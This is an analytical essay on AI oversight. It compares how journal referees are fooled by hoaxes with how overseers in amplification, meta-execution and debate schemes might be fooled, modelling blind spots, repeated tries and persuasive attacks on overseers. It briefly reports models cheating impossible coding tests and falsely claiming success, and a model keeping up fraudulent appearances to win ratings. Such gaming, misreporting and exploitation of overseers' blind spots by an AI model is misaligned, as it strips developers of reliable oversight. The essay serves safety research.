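# Journal referees and overseers in AI amplification trees: how far hoaxes on one inform us about the other

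## What referees and overseers do, and how their conditions differ

In peer review, a journal or conference asks outside experts, called referees, to read a submitted paper and advise on whether to publish it. Amplification is a proposal from AI safety research for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for one person. An overseer splits a question into parts, gives the parts to assistants, and combines their answers. Peer review and amplification both depend on people reading texts that they did not write and often cannot check in full.

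Hoaxers have got deliberate nonsense past journal referees, and referees have missed many of the errors that researchers planted in test manuscripts. Some people infer that the overseers in an amplification scheme would pass nonsense too. This is an argument from analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the two jobs are.

### The referee's job

Referees advise the editor, who makes the decision, so a published hoax has also got past an editor. Barnett, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers' recommendations*, describe the usual arrangement, in which two to four peers send comments and a recommendation, and the editor uses these to decide whether to accept, revise or reject. Editors sometimes overrule even unanimous referees. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* followed 2,264 refereed manuscripts. The editors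 rejected 20% of those that no referee wanted to reject, and at the first decision they did not reject about one in nine of those that every referee wanted to reject.

Most estimates of the time a referee spends on a review fall between three and five hours. Barnett and colleagues asked referees at three journals just after they had filed their reports and got a median of three hours, compared with five in an earlier international survey. *Scientific sinkhole* puts the median at four hours for a first review and two for a re-review. In SciPinion's company poll, *The Current State of Scientific Peer Review Activity*, 41% of respondents said two to four hours and 31% said four to eight. Evaluators for The Unjournal, which commissions assessments of research papers, spend a median of eight hours, according to Reinstein's *Inside The Unjournal* (2025). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*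 (2026), a model of conference reviewing, assumes two hours for a full review. The other figures are referees' own estimates, so they are rough too.

Journals mostly do not pay for these hours. *Scientific sinkhole* values a first review at $179 of the referee's salary, which the referee or an employer donates. Moreno (2026), a journal's editor-in-chief, writes in *Peer Review at Capacity* that institutions still treat reviewing as "invisible service", and that editors may settle for available referees rather than ideal ones. Bogner and Verdecchia (2026), in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, surveyed 120 reviewers in one field and estimated that they average 25 to 32 reviews a year. At four hours each, that is about three working weeks. Of these reviewers, 110 named workload as an obstacle to good reviews, 64 said that their assigned papers were too far from their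 expertise, and 82 complained that other people's reviews were shallow or very short. The sample was mostly senior and European, and probably more conscientious than average.

Referees are also getting harder to recruit. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) cites figures from Silverchair, the company behind the ScholarOne submission system, showing that the share of review invitations researchers accept fell from 43% in 2018 to 22%. Silverchair reports that the pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025, but the number of invitations more than doubled.

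How often referees advise rejection depends heavily on the journal. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* covers 554 reports for Deutsches Ärzteblatt International, of which 19.3% advised rejection and 73.6% advised acceptance after revision. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* found that, of 1,017 reports, 28% advised rejection, 30% major revision, and 7% acceptance without changes. The Journal of Financial Economics is at the other end of the range. Using data on 23,929 reports, Hrazdil, Král and colleagues (2026) found in *On the determinants of journal rejection rates* that its referees recommend accepting under 7% of papers on average, and that the median referee had never recommended accepting one. Those data count one report per paper however many revisions it went through, so they are not exactly comparable with the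 medical figures. *Do Journals Have Preferences?* reports that referees at the Journal of Higher Education recommended acceptance 10.6% of the time between 2017 and 2022. Referees at all four journals rarely recommend acceptance without revision, but at the two medical journals the most common advice by far was to revise, which means the paper could still be published.

A high rejection rate also doesn't show that referees are catching falsehoods. Bogner and Verdecchia asked reviewers for their most frequent reasons to reject. Reviewers mentioned weak methodological rigour most often (101 times), but they also mentioned an unclear contribution (76) and insufficient novelty (67). They mentioned ethical issues such as plagiarism only 8 times. A referee can reject a paper for any of the leading reasons without doubting that the experiment took place.

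### The presumption of good faith

Melinda Baldwin, a historian of science at the University of Maryland, told The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, that most scientists approach a manuscript with a "collegial assumption of honesty", trusting the authors to describe their set-up and results truthfully. A referee who assumes this is unlikely to search the data for signs of fabrication. Voicing a suspicion is also awkward, because the editor knows who wrote the report, and a junior scientist may fear looking petty or malicious. Baldwin could think of no documented case in which referees uncovered fraud before publication, although she thought such cases had probably occurred and stayed confidential.

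Several readers replied that they had seen referees catch fraud. One, who works in research integrity, said that referees spot manipulated images and made-up references, among other things. An editor had seen referees identify fraud, but then had to coax them into describing the details without accusation so that the journal could pursue the matter. Another commenter suggested that peer review stops most fraud in private, and that only a small part is published.

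These anecdotes can't give us a catch rate, but they do show that the hoax record is unreliable as a statistic. It consists largely of deceptions that got through, and we don't know how many others editors and referees quietly stopped. So the published cases prove that referees can be fooled but are very little evidence of how often it happens.

### Amplification, distillation and HCH

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out the scheme that the analogy is about. They wanted to train an AI system on tasks where a human can neither demonstrate the right answer nor recognise it, such as designing a transit system. So they let a human expert, H, call on several copies of the current model, X. H reads a question, poses a sub-question, gets X's answer, poses another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes a final answer. They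 call the combination of H and the copies Amplifyᴴ(X).

A small tree, with invented answers, looks like this:

- **Question to the top node:** Should the city build transit plan A or plan B?
  - **Sub-question 1:** Which plan serves riders better? *Answer: A, by about a tenth more trips.*
  - **Sub-question 2:** Which plan costs less over thirty years? *Answer: B, by about a third.*
- **Combined answer:** B, because the extra trips are not worth the extra money.

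A node is an overseer at one place in the tree. Here the top node makes a value judgement, weighing trips against money, from two short lines of text, without ever opening the ridership forecast or the construction budget. The node below might read the forecast or split its own question further, by route or by group of passengers.

Distillation makes this process practical. X trains on pairs of questions and final answers until it can produce in one step what H and the assistants produced together. The new X then serves as the assistant in the next round. At the start X answers at random and H does all the work. X then learns to copy the simple answers, which lets H manage slightly harder questions, and so on. To save H's time, the designers also train a second model, H′, to imitate H's choices of sub-question and final answer, and H′ generates most of the training data. The overseer at a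 given node is therefore often a model of a person. If H tends to believe a certain kind of bad argument, a faithful H′ will reproduce that tendency.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version, in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without limit. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* treats it as the limiting case of a scheme that caps the total number of calls in the tree. HCH can't be built, but researchers use it to ask whether the tree would be trustworthy if the machine learning worked perfectly, which separates weaknesses in the overseer from weaknesses in the training.

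### Answering and judging

An overseer may have one of two jobs. In the tree above, the overseer is a node that answers questions, and the model learns by copying the answers. Some of the text a node reads comes from assistants trained only to solve the sub-question. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage over a human organisation, since there are no incentives or office politics to manage. But outside documents and misleading questions can still enter the tree.

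The overseer's other job is to score the model's answers, with help from assistants, and training then pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Christiano and colleagues used only copying in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would need scoring. In the same paper, they describe the danger in a simpler setting, where a model trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction may "maintain fraudulent appearances" or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

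A judge is much more like a referee than a node is. Both judges and referees review work made by someone else, who benefits if they approve it. An assistant inside the tree has no real counterpart in peer review; the nearest is a referee's own research assistant. So anyone who cites a hoax as evidence about "overseers" should say which job they mean.

### How much text an overseer reads

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, noticed that people were using one name for two different kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who receives an input of any size, has between fifteen minutes and a day to deal with it, and looks at as much of it as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, whether they are the original question or answers to sub-questions. It can pass along material outside that set without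 reading it.

Low bandwidth is a security measure. The hope is that if every input is tiny, none has room for an attack. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively. A clever argument might persuade a node to sabotage the whole effort, and the same argument shown to ten copies of that node would persuade all ten. Saunders adds that one corrupted copy could pass the attack on to others.

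A referee who recommends a nonsense paper has made a mistake but is still willing to do the job. A text that turned an overseer against the job would cause a stranger failure. Hoaxes are direct evidence about mistaken approval, but only remote evidence about whether a text could do this.

Saunders reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases, and 10³⁰ corresponds to about seven words. Ordinary English is more predictable than arbitrary strings of words, so the same number of possibilities allows for longer passages, and Saunders puts the range at 10 to 38 words of typical text. The median paper in the F1000Research part of Barnett and colleagues' sample ran to 3,246 words, more than eighty times the upper figure, so journal referees are all high-bandwidth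 readers.

Christiano's original numbers were for a slightly different quantity. He imagined drawing queries at random from the sort that a well-meaning person might pose, and asked how many draws it would take to hit an attack on a thoughtful AI researcher whom colleagues had briefed on every known issue. He felt "pretty safe" at 10⁸ and "pretty unsafe" at 10³⁰, and did not know where in between attacks would begin. Both figures are intuitions, and they are 22 orders of magnitude apart. A team of people writing queries could test the lower figure but could never reach the higher one. One person writing a query every thirty seconds, full time, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. Christiano guessed that people deliberately hunting for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If he is right, a year's work by ten people is equivalent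 to between 20 million and 2 billion random draws, a range that includes 10⁸.

The restriction greatly limits what each overseer can do. No node in a low-bandwidth tree could read a whole sentence to translate it, and because the set of inputs is finite, a lookup table could in principle replace the person. Saunders thought that some version of the high-bandwidth design could be built immediately, but that Christiano's optimism was about the low-bandwidth design, and warned against assuming that one design has the reassuring features of both.

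### The conditions side by side

Referees see a filtered stream of papers, because editors reject many submissions without peer review. *Anales del Sistema Sanitario de Navarra in 2025* reports that the journal rejected 76.3% of the submissions it decided on that year, and that 84.4% of those rejections came without peer review. No one knows what share of the papers that reach referees is fabricated. The mix of answers an overseer sees shifts during training, because the model that supplies them keeps changing.

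An author rejected by one journal can submit to another. *The Rocky Road to Rejection Resilience* is one researcher's record of 47 manuscripts that were rejected at least once between 2019 and 2023, and journals eventually published 36 of them. A hoaxer can also keep submitting, but each attempt takes weeks or months. A model in training gets another attempt with every output the overseer scores.

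Referees often disagree. *Peer review trends in six fisheries science journals* found that two referees of the same manuscript agreed 63% of the time, and three agreed 44% of the time. Bogner and Verdecchia recount that when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2021, the committees reached different decisions on 23% of them, and the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted list would change on a rerun. Copies of a single overseer would disagree far less.

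| Condition | Journal referee | Overseer, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption about the source | The author reports honestly | A node may trust its assistants; a judge has no need to trust the model |
| Warning | Usually none about deception | Designers can brief the overseer on known attacks |
| Pay | Mostly none | A wage, if the developer chooses |
| Time | About 3 to 5 hours per paper | 15 minutes to a day per input at high bandwidth |
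| Access to evidence | The manuscript; seldom the raw data | Whatever the design lets through, down to a few words at low bandwidth |
| Help from a critic | Other referees, none with the task of attacking the paper | A person or model can search for faults and point them out |
| Base rate of unsound items | Unknown for fraud; editors filter first | Depends on the model and changes during training |
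| Tries open to the author | One journal at a time | One for every output that the overseer scores |
| Independence of readers | Separate people who often disagree | Copies that share the same weaknesses |
| What follows a miss | A false paper in print, which later readers may expose | A wrong answer moves up the tree, or training reinforces the behaviour that earned approval |

The middle column describes an existing practice with decades of records, while the right-hand column mostly describes a plan. So far, overseers have been warned, paid and assisted only in small experiments, which generally try one or two of these conditions at a time. In the 2018 paper, a hand-coded algorithm stood in for H, the human overseer. It was consulted between 6,000 and 24,000 times for each of five puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The models learned almost as fast as they did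 from correct answers, but Christiano and colleagues said the experiments could not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. In 2025, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that researchers hope will keep advanced systems controllable.

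## Theory: how warning, effort, search and tree structure change the chance of being fooled

A referee who recommends a nonsense paper may have noticed nothing odd, or may have noticed something but decided it wasn't enough to object to. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, treats these as different failures. A warning mostly helps readers who notice faults but keep quiet about them, and does little for readers who see nothing wrong. A powerful search for persuasive text could leave any reader seeing nothing wrong.

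### One reader

In a simple model, every text arouses some suspicion in the reader, who objects when it passes a threshold. Unsound texts arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the levels overlap. An objection to an unsound text is a hit, and an objection to a sound one is a false alarm. *Beyond detection rate* sets out the same scheme for research on sustained attention.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is how far the reader's threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages, so a reader with a high c needs a lot of evidence before objecting. Experimenters work backwards from the rates they observe. *Perceptual learning of detection of textures in noise*, a study of vision, uses the standard formulas d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]. Here H is the hit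 rate, FA is the false alarm rate, and z is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the two rates gives:

- hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The readers in this table are invented, to show how the formulas behave.

| Reader | d′ | c | Unsound texts objected to | Sound texts objected to |
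|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% |
| Warned | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| Trusting, more effort | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Trusting, optimized input | 0 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Warned, optimized input | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Warning the trusting reader and making that reader work harder have the same effect on the hit rate, but the warning nearly doubles the false alarms, while the extra effort cuts them by more than half. Real interventions fit this model less neatly. A warned referee may ask for the raw data, which would raise d′ as well as lower c, and a referee with twice the time but no access to the data may not become much more sensitive. Experiments would have to measure how much pay and warnings affect actual readers.

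When d′ is 0, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate whatever the criterion. The warned reader in the last row catches more unsound texts than the trusting one, but could do equally well by tossing a coin. A search for approval can also make d′ negative, if it finds unsound texts that look better than honest work. With d′ = −1 and c = 0.5, the reader objects to 16% of the unsound texts and 50% of the sound ones.

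The formulas assume that suspicion varies as much among unsound texts as among sound ones. *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* drops that assumption, which makes the d′ = 0 case slightly better for the reader. Suppose unsound texts look no worse on average but vary twice as much. A reader with c = 1 then objects to 31% of them and to 16% of sound texts, because the clumsiest fakes still stand out. A search that discards clumsy attempts would remove this advantage too.

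A hoax also measures only one of the two rates. If journals accept half of the hoaxes they receive, their hit rate is 50%, but very different readers could produce that figure. One is the trusting reader in the table. Another can't tell sound papers from unsound ones (d′ = 0) and objects to half of everything. A third is discerning but very reluctant to object (d′ = 3, c = 1.5), and objects to only about one sound paper in 740.

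If a warning lowers each reader's criterion by 0.5, every hit rate rises to 69%. The false alarm rate becomes 31% for the trusting reader, 69% for the indiscriminate one and 0.6% for the discerning one. The same hoax result could therefore come from a warning that solves most of the problem or from one that achieves nothing. To find out which, a hoaxer would also have to submit comparable sound papers and count how many the journals rejected.

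### What an objection is worth

How often an objection is right depends on the base rate, the share of unsound items among everything the reader sees. If 10 of 1,000 papers are unsound, the trusting reader objects to 5 of them and to 157 sound papers. The warned reader objects to 7 of them and to 305 sound papers. If 500 of the 1,000 were unsound, the same readers would look far more competent because most of their objections would be right.

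| Reader | Objections that are right, 1% base rate | Objections that are right, 50% base rate | Approved texts that are unsound, 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 3% | 76% | 37% |
| Warned | 2% | 69% | 31% |
| Trusting, more effort | 9% | 91% | 25% |
| Optimized input, any criterion | 1% | 50% | 50% |

The warning makes each objection slightly less reliable, because a warned reader objects on weaker evidence. But it also lowers the share of approved texts that are unsound, which is what matters if approval lets an answer through.

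How suspicious should a reader be? In this model, with base rate p, the criterion that minimises the expected cost of mistakes is

c* = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

Suppose a reader has d′ = 1 and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm. At a base rate of 50%, c* is 0, which is the warned reader's criterion. At a base rate of 1%, c* is 4.6, and the reader should object to almost nothing. The trusting reader's criterion of 0.5 would be right at that base rate if a miss did about 60 times as much harm as a false alarm.

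So referees may be right to presume good faith, if fabricated papers are rare and accusing an honest colleague is harmful. A hoaxer exploits a threshold for suspicion that suits ordinary submissions. An overseer who expects many unsound answers has good reason to set a lower threshold, and to that extent hoaxes overstate how vulnerable overseers are.

This reassurance may not last through training. If training works, most of the model's answers become sound, and an overseer who stays suspicious mostly penalizes sound ones. When only 1% of answers are faulty, the warned reader raises about 44 false alarms for every fault caught. If the overseer's scores are the training signal, those false alarms also teach the model to avoid sound answers that look suspicious. A developer would then be tempted to make the overseer more trusting, just when the remaining faults are rare.

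### Repeated tries

So far each text has had one try. Suppose instead that an unsound text has a 5% chance of getting past the reader on each try, and its author can keep trying. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 23% for 5 tries, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100.

Research on letting AI models try a problem many times has to deal with the same arithmetic. In these systems a generator produces candidate answers and a verifier, which may be a test suite or another model, accepts or rejects them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes the process with the probability p that a candidate is correct, the probability τ that the verifier accepts a correct one, and the probability f that it accepts a wrong one. Among accepted candidates, the share that are correct is therefore

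τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the generator is right one time in ten, two thirds of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right one time in a hundred, only 15% are. The verifier is equally good in both cases, but on the harder question wrong answers outnumber right ones so heavily that most accepted answers are wrong. Trying again makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but doesn't improve these proportions.

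The problem is easy to overlook when there are few tries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most the number of tries, N, times the average false-acceptance rate, f. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most one percentage point over ten tries. At a thousand tries the bound is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out, and the success rate reaches a ceiling that more sampling cannot raise.

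Experiments have found this pattern. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) tested two Llama models on programming problems and counted a program as a false positive if it passed the supplied tests but contained subtle bugs. The false positive rate rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and kept failing at the hard ones until a flawed program passed the tests. If a false positive does enough harm relative to the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts is zero. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had human experts recheck mathematical answers that had passed a verifier. Answers to problems that had needed more attempts were more often wrong, and language models acting as judges underestimated how often they were wrong.

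Approval from an overseer who scores answers is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is good when it comes after many rejections. A journal editor would have similar reason to doubt a paper that nineteen other journals had rejected, but editors usually don't know about earlier rejections.

### Lapses and blind spots

The 64% figure assumed that each try is independent. Whether that is realistic depends on why the reader misses 5% of unsound texts. A tired reader might have lapses and miss any unsound text one time in twenty. Another reader might have a blind spot, always accepting the same 5% of unsound texts and always rejecting the rest. A single test with random texts gives the same result for both readers.

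Rereading corrects lapses. If three independent readings decide by majority, a 5% chance of a miss drops to 0.7%, and an author's chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries drops from 64% to 14%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general bound for a run in which a checker makes up to M accept-or-reject decisions. Suppose that each check accepts an unsound candidate with probability at most 1/3, and that the checks are independent and happen after the candidate has been fixed. Then a majority vote over an odd number of checks N ≥ 18 ln(M/δ) keeps the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run to at most δ. For a 1% risk, a thousand decisions need 209 checks each and a million need 333, so a search a thousand times longer needs only about 60% more checks per decision.

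The assumption fails when the overseer has a blind spot. If an argument convinces the overseer on every reading, the chance that a check accepts it is close to 1, and 333 readings produce 333 mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* likewise treats repeated verdicts on one candidate as dependent, because some candidates are inherently more likely to pass than others.

Once a model in training has happened on a blind spot in its overseer, it also no longer needs to search. Training reinforces whatever earned approval, so a kind of argument that first passed by luck can become the model's usual output. Journals are partly protected because a hoaxer who has found one gullible referee will face a different referee next time.

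Christiano made much the same distinction between two problems that an amplification scheme has to solve. Reliability amplification reduces the probability that a well-meaning system fails on a given input, and security amplification reduces the prevalence of inputs on which that probability is unacceptably high. He preferred to measure security by how difficult it is to find a bad input, rather than by how likely a random input is to be bad. If finding a bad input takes more work than anyone could ever do, the system is safe in practice even though bad inputs exist.

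This measure changes how much we can learn from a hoax. A hoax that succeeds at the first attempt shows that inputs that fool referees are very easy to find, but a failed hoax shows little about whether a determined search would succeed. An overseer can be secure against ten people working for a year but insecure against a model that produces a billion outputs.

### Errors selected to escape notice

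Training on human approval also changes which errors a reviewer meets. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, where they discuss a plan for AI agents to do AI safety research that people review. This training rewards work that looks correct to the reviewer. That is the same as rewarding correctness if the reviewer's judgement is good, but if it is systematically flawed, the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

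A toy calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of a model's conspicuous errors and 10% of its inconspicuous ones, and that it makes equal numbers of each. Reviewers then catch 50% of all errors, and nine in ten of those they miss are inconspicuous. If the next version of the model makes the two kinds of error in that nine-to-one ratio, reviewers catch only 18% of its errors, even though they are as good as before at spotting each kind. After another round, they catch 11%.

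The catch rate can fall without more errors getting through in total, as when training removes the conspicuous errors and leaves the others untouched. Such training improves the model, but a reviewer who used to find faults in half of the flawed work and now finds hardly any may mistakenly conclude that the work has become almost faultless.

Trials with planted errors have the same problem. A researcher who plants errors in a manuscript chooses ones that seem natural, so the trial measures something like the 50% of the first round. An overseer late in training would see a different mixture of errors. In this respect, such trials understate the overseer's vulnerability, by an amount that depends on how many blind spots the overseer has and how hard the training searches for them.

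Researchers writing ordinary papers also try to please referees, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that reviewers miss errors in human research. But they give further reasons to expect AI-generated errors to be harder to spot. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, so nobody thinks to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and people may be unable to understand some of their arguments.

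Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval concentrates errors, but they do not measure how much. Their evidence that models make such errors in the first place comes from developers' reports on models of early 2026. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but expect this to become more difficult as tasks get harder.

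They also explain why science has survived its referees' mistakes. Later work often corrects errors that reviewers missed. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. But an overseer's approval may be the last check before a developer deploys a dangerous system, and then there might be no later work to correct a mistake.

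### Meta-execution

If the weak point is a person reading a persuasive text, one remedy is to have nobody read the whole text. Christiano proposed this in 2016 under the name meta-execution. It is closely related to low-bandwidth oversight, in which each node receives only a few words.

Suppose the tree is given a sentence. The top node receives only a description of it, such as "the sentence whose list of words is [x]", where [x] stands for something that other nodes can examine. Each word goes to a different node, which answers questions about that word. Further nodes combine these answers into a structure, such as "the claim that [y] has the property [z]". The tree can then work with the meaning of the sentence even though no single node has read it.

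Christiano tried the idea on an imaginary person who malfunctions on seeing a particular three-word phrase. An attacker cannot simply send the phrase, because no node is shown the three words together. The attacker has to create a situation in which the nodes are likely to put those words side by side themselves while working on the problem, which is much harder if they choose their wording partly at random. This protection works even if nobody knows the phrase, as security amplification requires.

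He hoped to alternate this step with distillation, so that each new model would inherit fewer of the person's weaknesses than the last. If each round made bad inputs ten times harder to find, six rounds would make them a million times harder to find.

An unreasonably compelling argument is a more serious test. Christiano meant an argument that would convince a person without giving them good reason, perhaps because something cleverer than a human had composed it. Breaking the argument into words doesn't help, because someone still has to decide whether the conclusion follows. Meta-execution would have to handle that decision abstractly too. One node might ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], without unpacking any of them, and pass the parts to other nodes.

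Christiano suggested a way to recognise such an argument. Suppose you are told beforehand that a certain source will present an argument, that you will evaluate it in a certain way, and that you will end up believing X. If the evaluation is sound, this description alone should persuade you of X. If the description would instead make you think you shouldn't have been persuaded, something is wrong with the evaluation. A node that sees only an outline of the reasoning could therefore notice a trick that fooled the node that read the details.

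Some arguments might pass this test at every level. The argument convinces the reader, an outline of the reader's reasoning convinces the next node, an outline of that convinces the next, and so on. Repeating the test would not remove such an argument. Christiano found it hard to imagine a plainly wrong argument with this property, and wasn't sure that "unreasonable" would be the right word for it. But a person's failure to imagine an argument is weak evidence about what a powerful search would find.

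Splitting also has to stop somewhere. People have intuitions that they can report within twenty seconds but can't explain or break down, and an attacker could make the whole question depend on an unreliable one. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem for decomposition in general, which is that some of the parts still require judgements on which experts disagree. They think splitting a task is useful as long as people judge the parts better than the whole, and regard it as an open question how far this holds for AI safety research.

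Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Little work on it has followed. Even in the original version, he said it would remove weaknesses that come from the human but not those that the learning process introduces. It also could not by itself protect an overseer from the model the overseer is training, since distillation already depends on somebody judging that model's work properly. So even a successful version would do more for the nodes that answer questions than for the judge, whose job is most like a referee's.

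### Copies in a tree

A node has to trust its assistants to some extent, because it would gain nothing from them if it redid all their work. Whether errors pile up in the tree depends on how often a node passes on a mistake it receives.

Take a tree with seven levels in which every node above the bottom asks three sub-questions. It has 1,093 nodes. Suppose that each has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious error, which makes about one error per run. Let r be the chance that a node passes on a serious error from one of its assistants. There are 3ᵏ nodes at k levels below the top, and an error from there arrives at the top with probability rᵏ. The average number of errors that reach the top is therefore

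0.001 × [1 + 3r + (3r)² + … + (3r)⁶]

If r is 0.3, this comes to about 0.005, or one error in 190 runs. It rises to about 0.03 if r is 0.5, and to 1.1 if nodes pass on every error. Extra levels do little harm when r is below 1/3, because errors die out faster than the tree grows, but when r is above 1/3 each extra level adds more errors than the last.

The value of r probably depends on the kind of error. For lapses, it may be close to 0. In the earlier transit example, the parent would immediately be suspicious if an assistant reported that plan A would attract more riders than the city has inhabitants. But r may be close to 1 for blind spots, such as a prejudice of the person behind every node. If an assistant accepts a bad argument because it appeals to that prejudice, the argument will probably convince the parent too, since the parent is a copy with the same prejudice.

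Agreement among copies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose ten reports all conclude that an AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all rest on the same assumption and it has a 10% chance of being false. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to have much more in common than human researchers do, because agents share weights, training data and training processes. They note that existing oversight schemes have no satisfactory way to combine probabilities when the errors are related. Researchers can measure how much different AI reviewers overlap.

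Since referees often disagree, a trick that works on one may fail on the next. Copies of a single overseer lack this protection, so in this respect hoaxes on journals understate the danger for overseers. Designers can restore some of the variety by making the "human" at each node a research group with written rules and outside advisers, instead of one person.

An error must also survive retelling to spread through the tree. A string of nonsense characters that confused a reader would probably do no further damage, because the reader's answer wouldn't contain the string. A misleading way of framing the question could spread far, since someone who adopts it will phrase the next sub-question in the same terms. So could a conspiracy theory that seems important to pass on, or a gloomy mood. A node that receives a slightly garbled version of any of these restores it from its own habits of thought.

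For the same reason, limits on message length may protect the tree less than they seem to. A short message may be unable to convert anyone, but it might only have to make the parent curious enough to ask another question, and the answer would bring the next piece of the argument. As a further safeguard, other nodes can read the transcripts and remove any branch that seems to have gone wrong. This roughly doubles the work of running the tree, and if the inspectors are copies of the same person, they may share the prejudice they are supposed to detect.

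### When people are wrong about a small fraction of questions

Theorists have tried to specify how much human error an oversight scheme can tolerate. Most of this work is about debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person settles the points they disagree on. In the theory, that person is an oracle, a source that a procedure can query but not inspect.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines a protocol of this kind. One debater states a probability for each step of a long computation. If the debate stops over a disputed step, a verifier consults the human about that step and declares the winner. The verifier asks the human far fewer questions than the whole computation would need. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that improves on the previous best, and proves that no protocol that uses human judgements only as a black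 box can outperform it on the class of problems it handles.

These guarantees apply to problems whose decomposition is stable, meaning that small changes in the human's answers have only a limited effect on the result. Stability is usually measured by a Lipschitz constant K. If no answer probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result changes by at most K times that amount. With K = 10, an error of one percentage point in every judgement can shift the result by at most ten points. But the bound depends on the largest single error. If the human is completely wrong about even one question, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Stability therefore protects against small errors across many questions, but not against blind spots, which are large errors on a few.

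In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the Bowkis paper, proposed starting from an assumption closer to the second case. Suppose people give wrong answers to at most a fraction ε of questions, drawn from some distribution μ, and nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Under Irving's rule, Bob can mark in advance a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ, and replace the human's answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives any such tampering.

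Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so that Bob may rewrite ten answers. If Alice's case is a chain of five steps, Bob needs to rewrite only one answer to break it. If she has eleven separate lines of argument that share no questions, and any one of them is enough, he can break ten and she still wins. Alice needs this redundancy under the rule because any single human judgement her case depends on could be mistaken.

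Bob's whole set of marked questions would be far too long to write out. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question as it comes up, resetting it every time. Random questions from μ then test whether the copy objects too often. The copy must have worked out a sensible policy in advance, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard.

The choice of μ raises a deeper difficulty. It could be the natural distribution (the questions people ordinarily meet) or the induced distribution (the questions trained debaters actually put to the human). A person might answer 99% of natural questions correctly while skilled debaters draw all their questions from the other 1%. The person would then answer every question in the debate incorrectly, even though the assumption about natural questions was true.

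Evidence from peer review has the same limitation. Referees' handling of ordinary submissions shows how they perform on a natural distribution. A hoax is slightly closer to an induced distribution, because someone wrote it to get it accepted, but a training process can shift the distribution much further. Developers do have the advantage that they can record every question debaters ask the human, and so inspect the induced distribution directly.

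Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could choose ε. To measure how often people are wrong, researchers need to know the right answers, and nobody knows them for many important questions. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers for comparison. This helps to estimate ε if μ is known, but μ is also hard to determine. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly.

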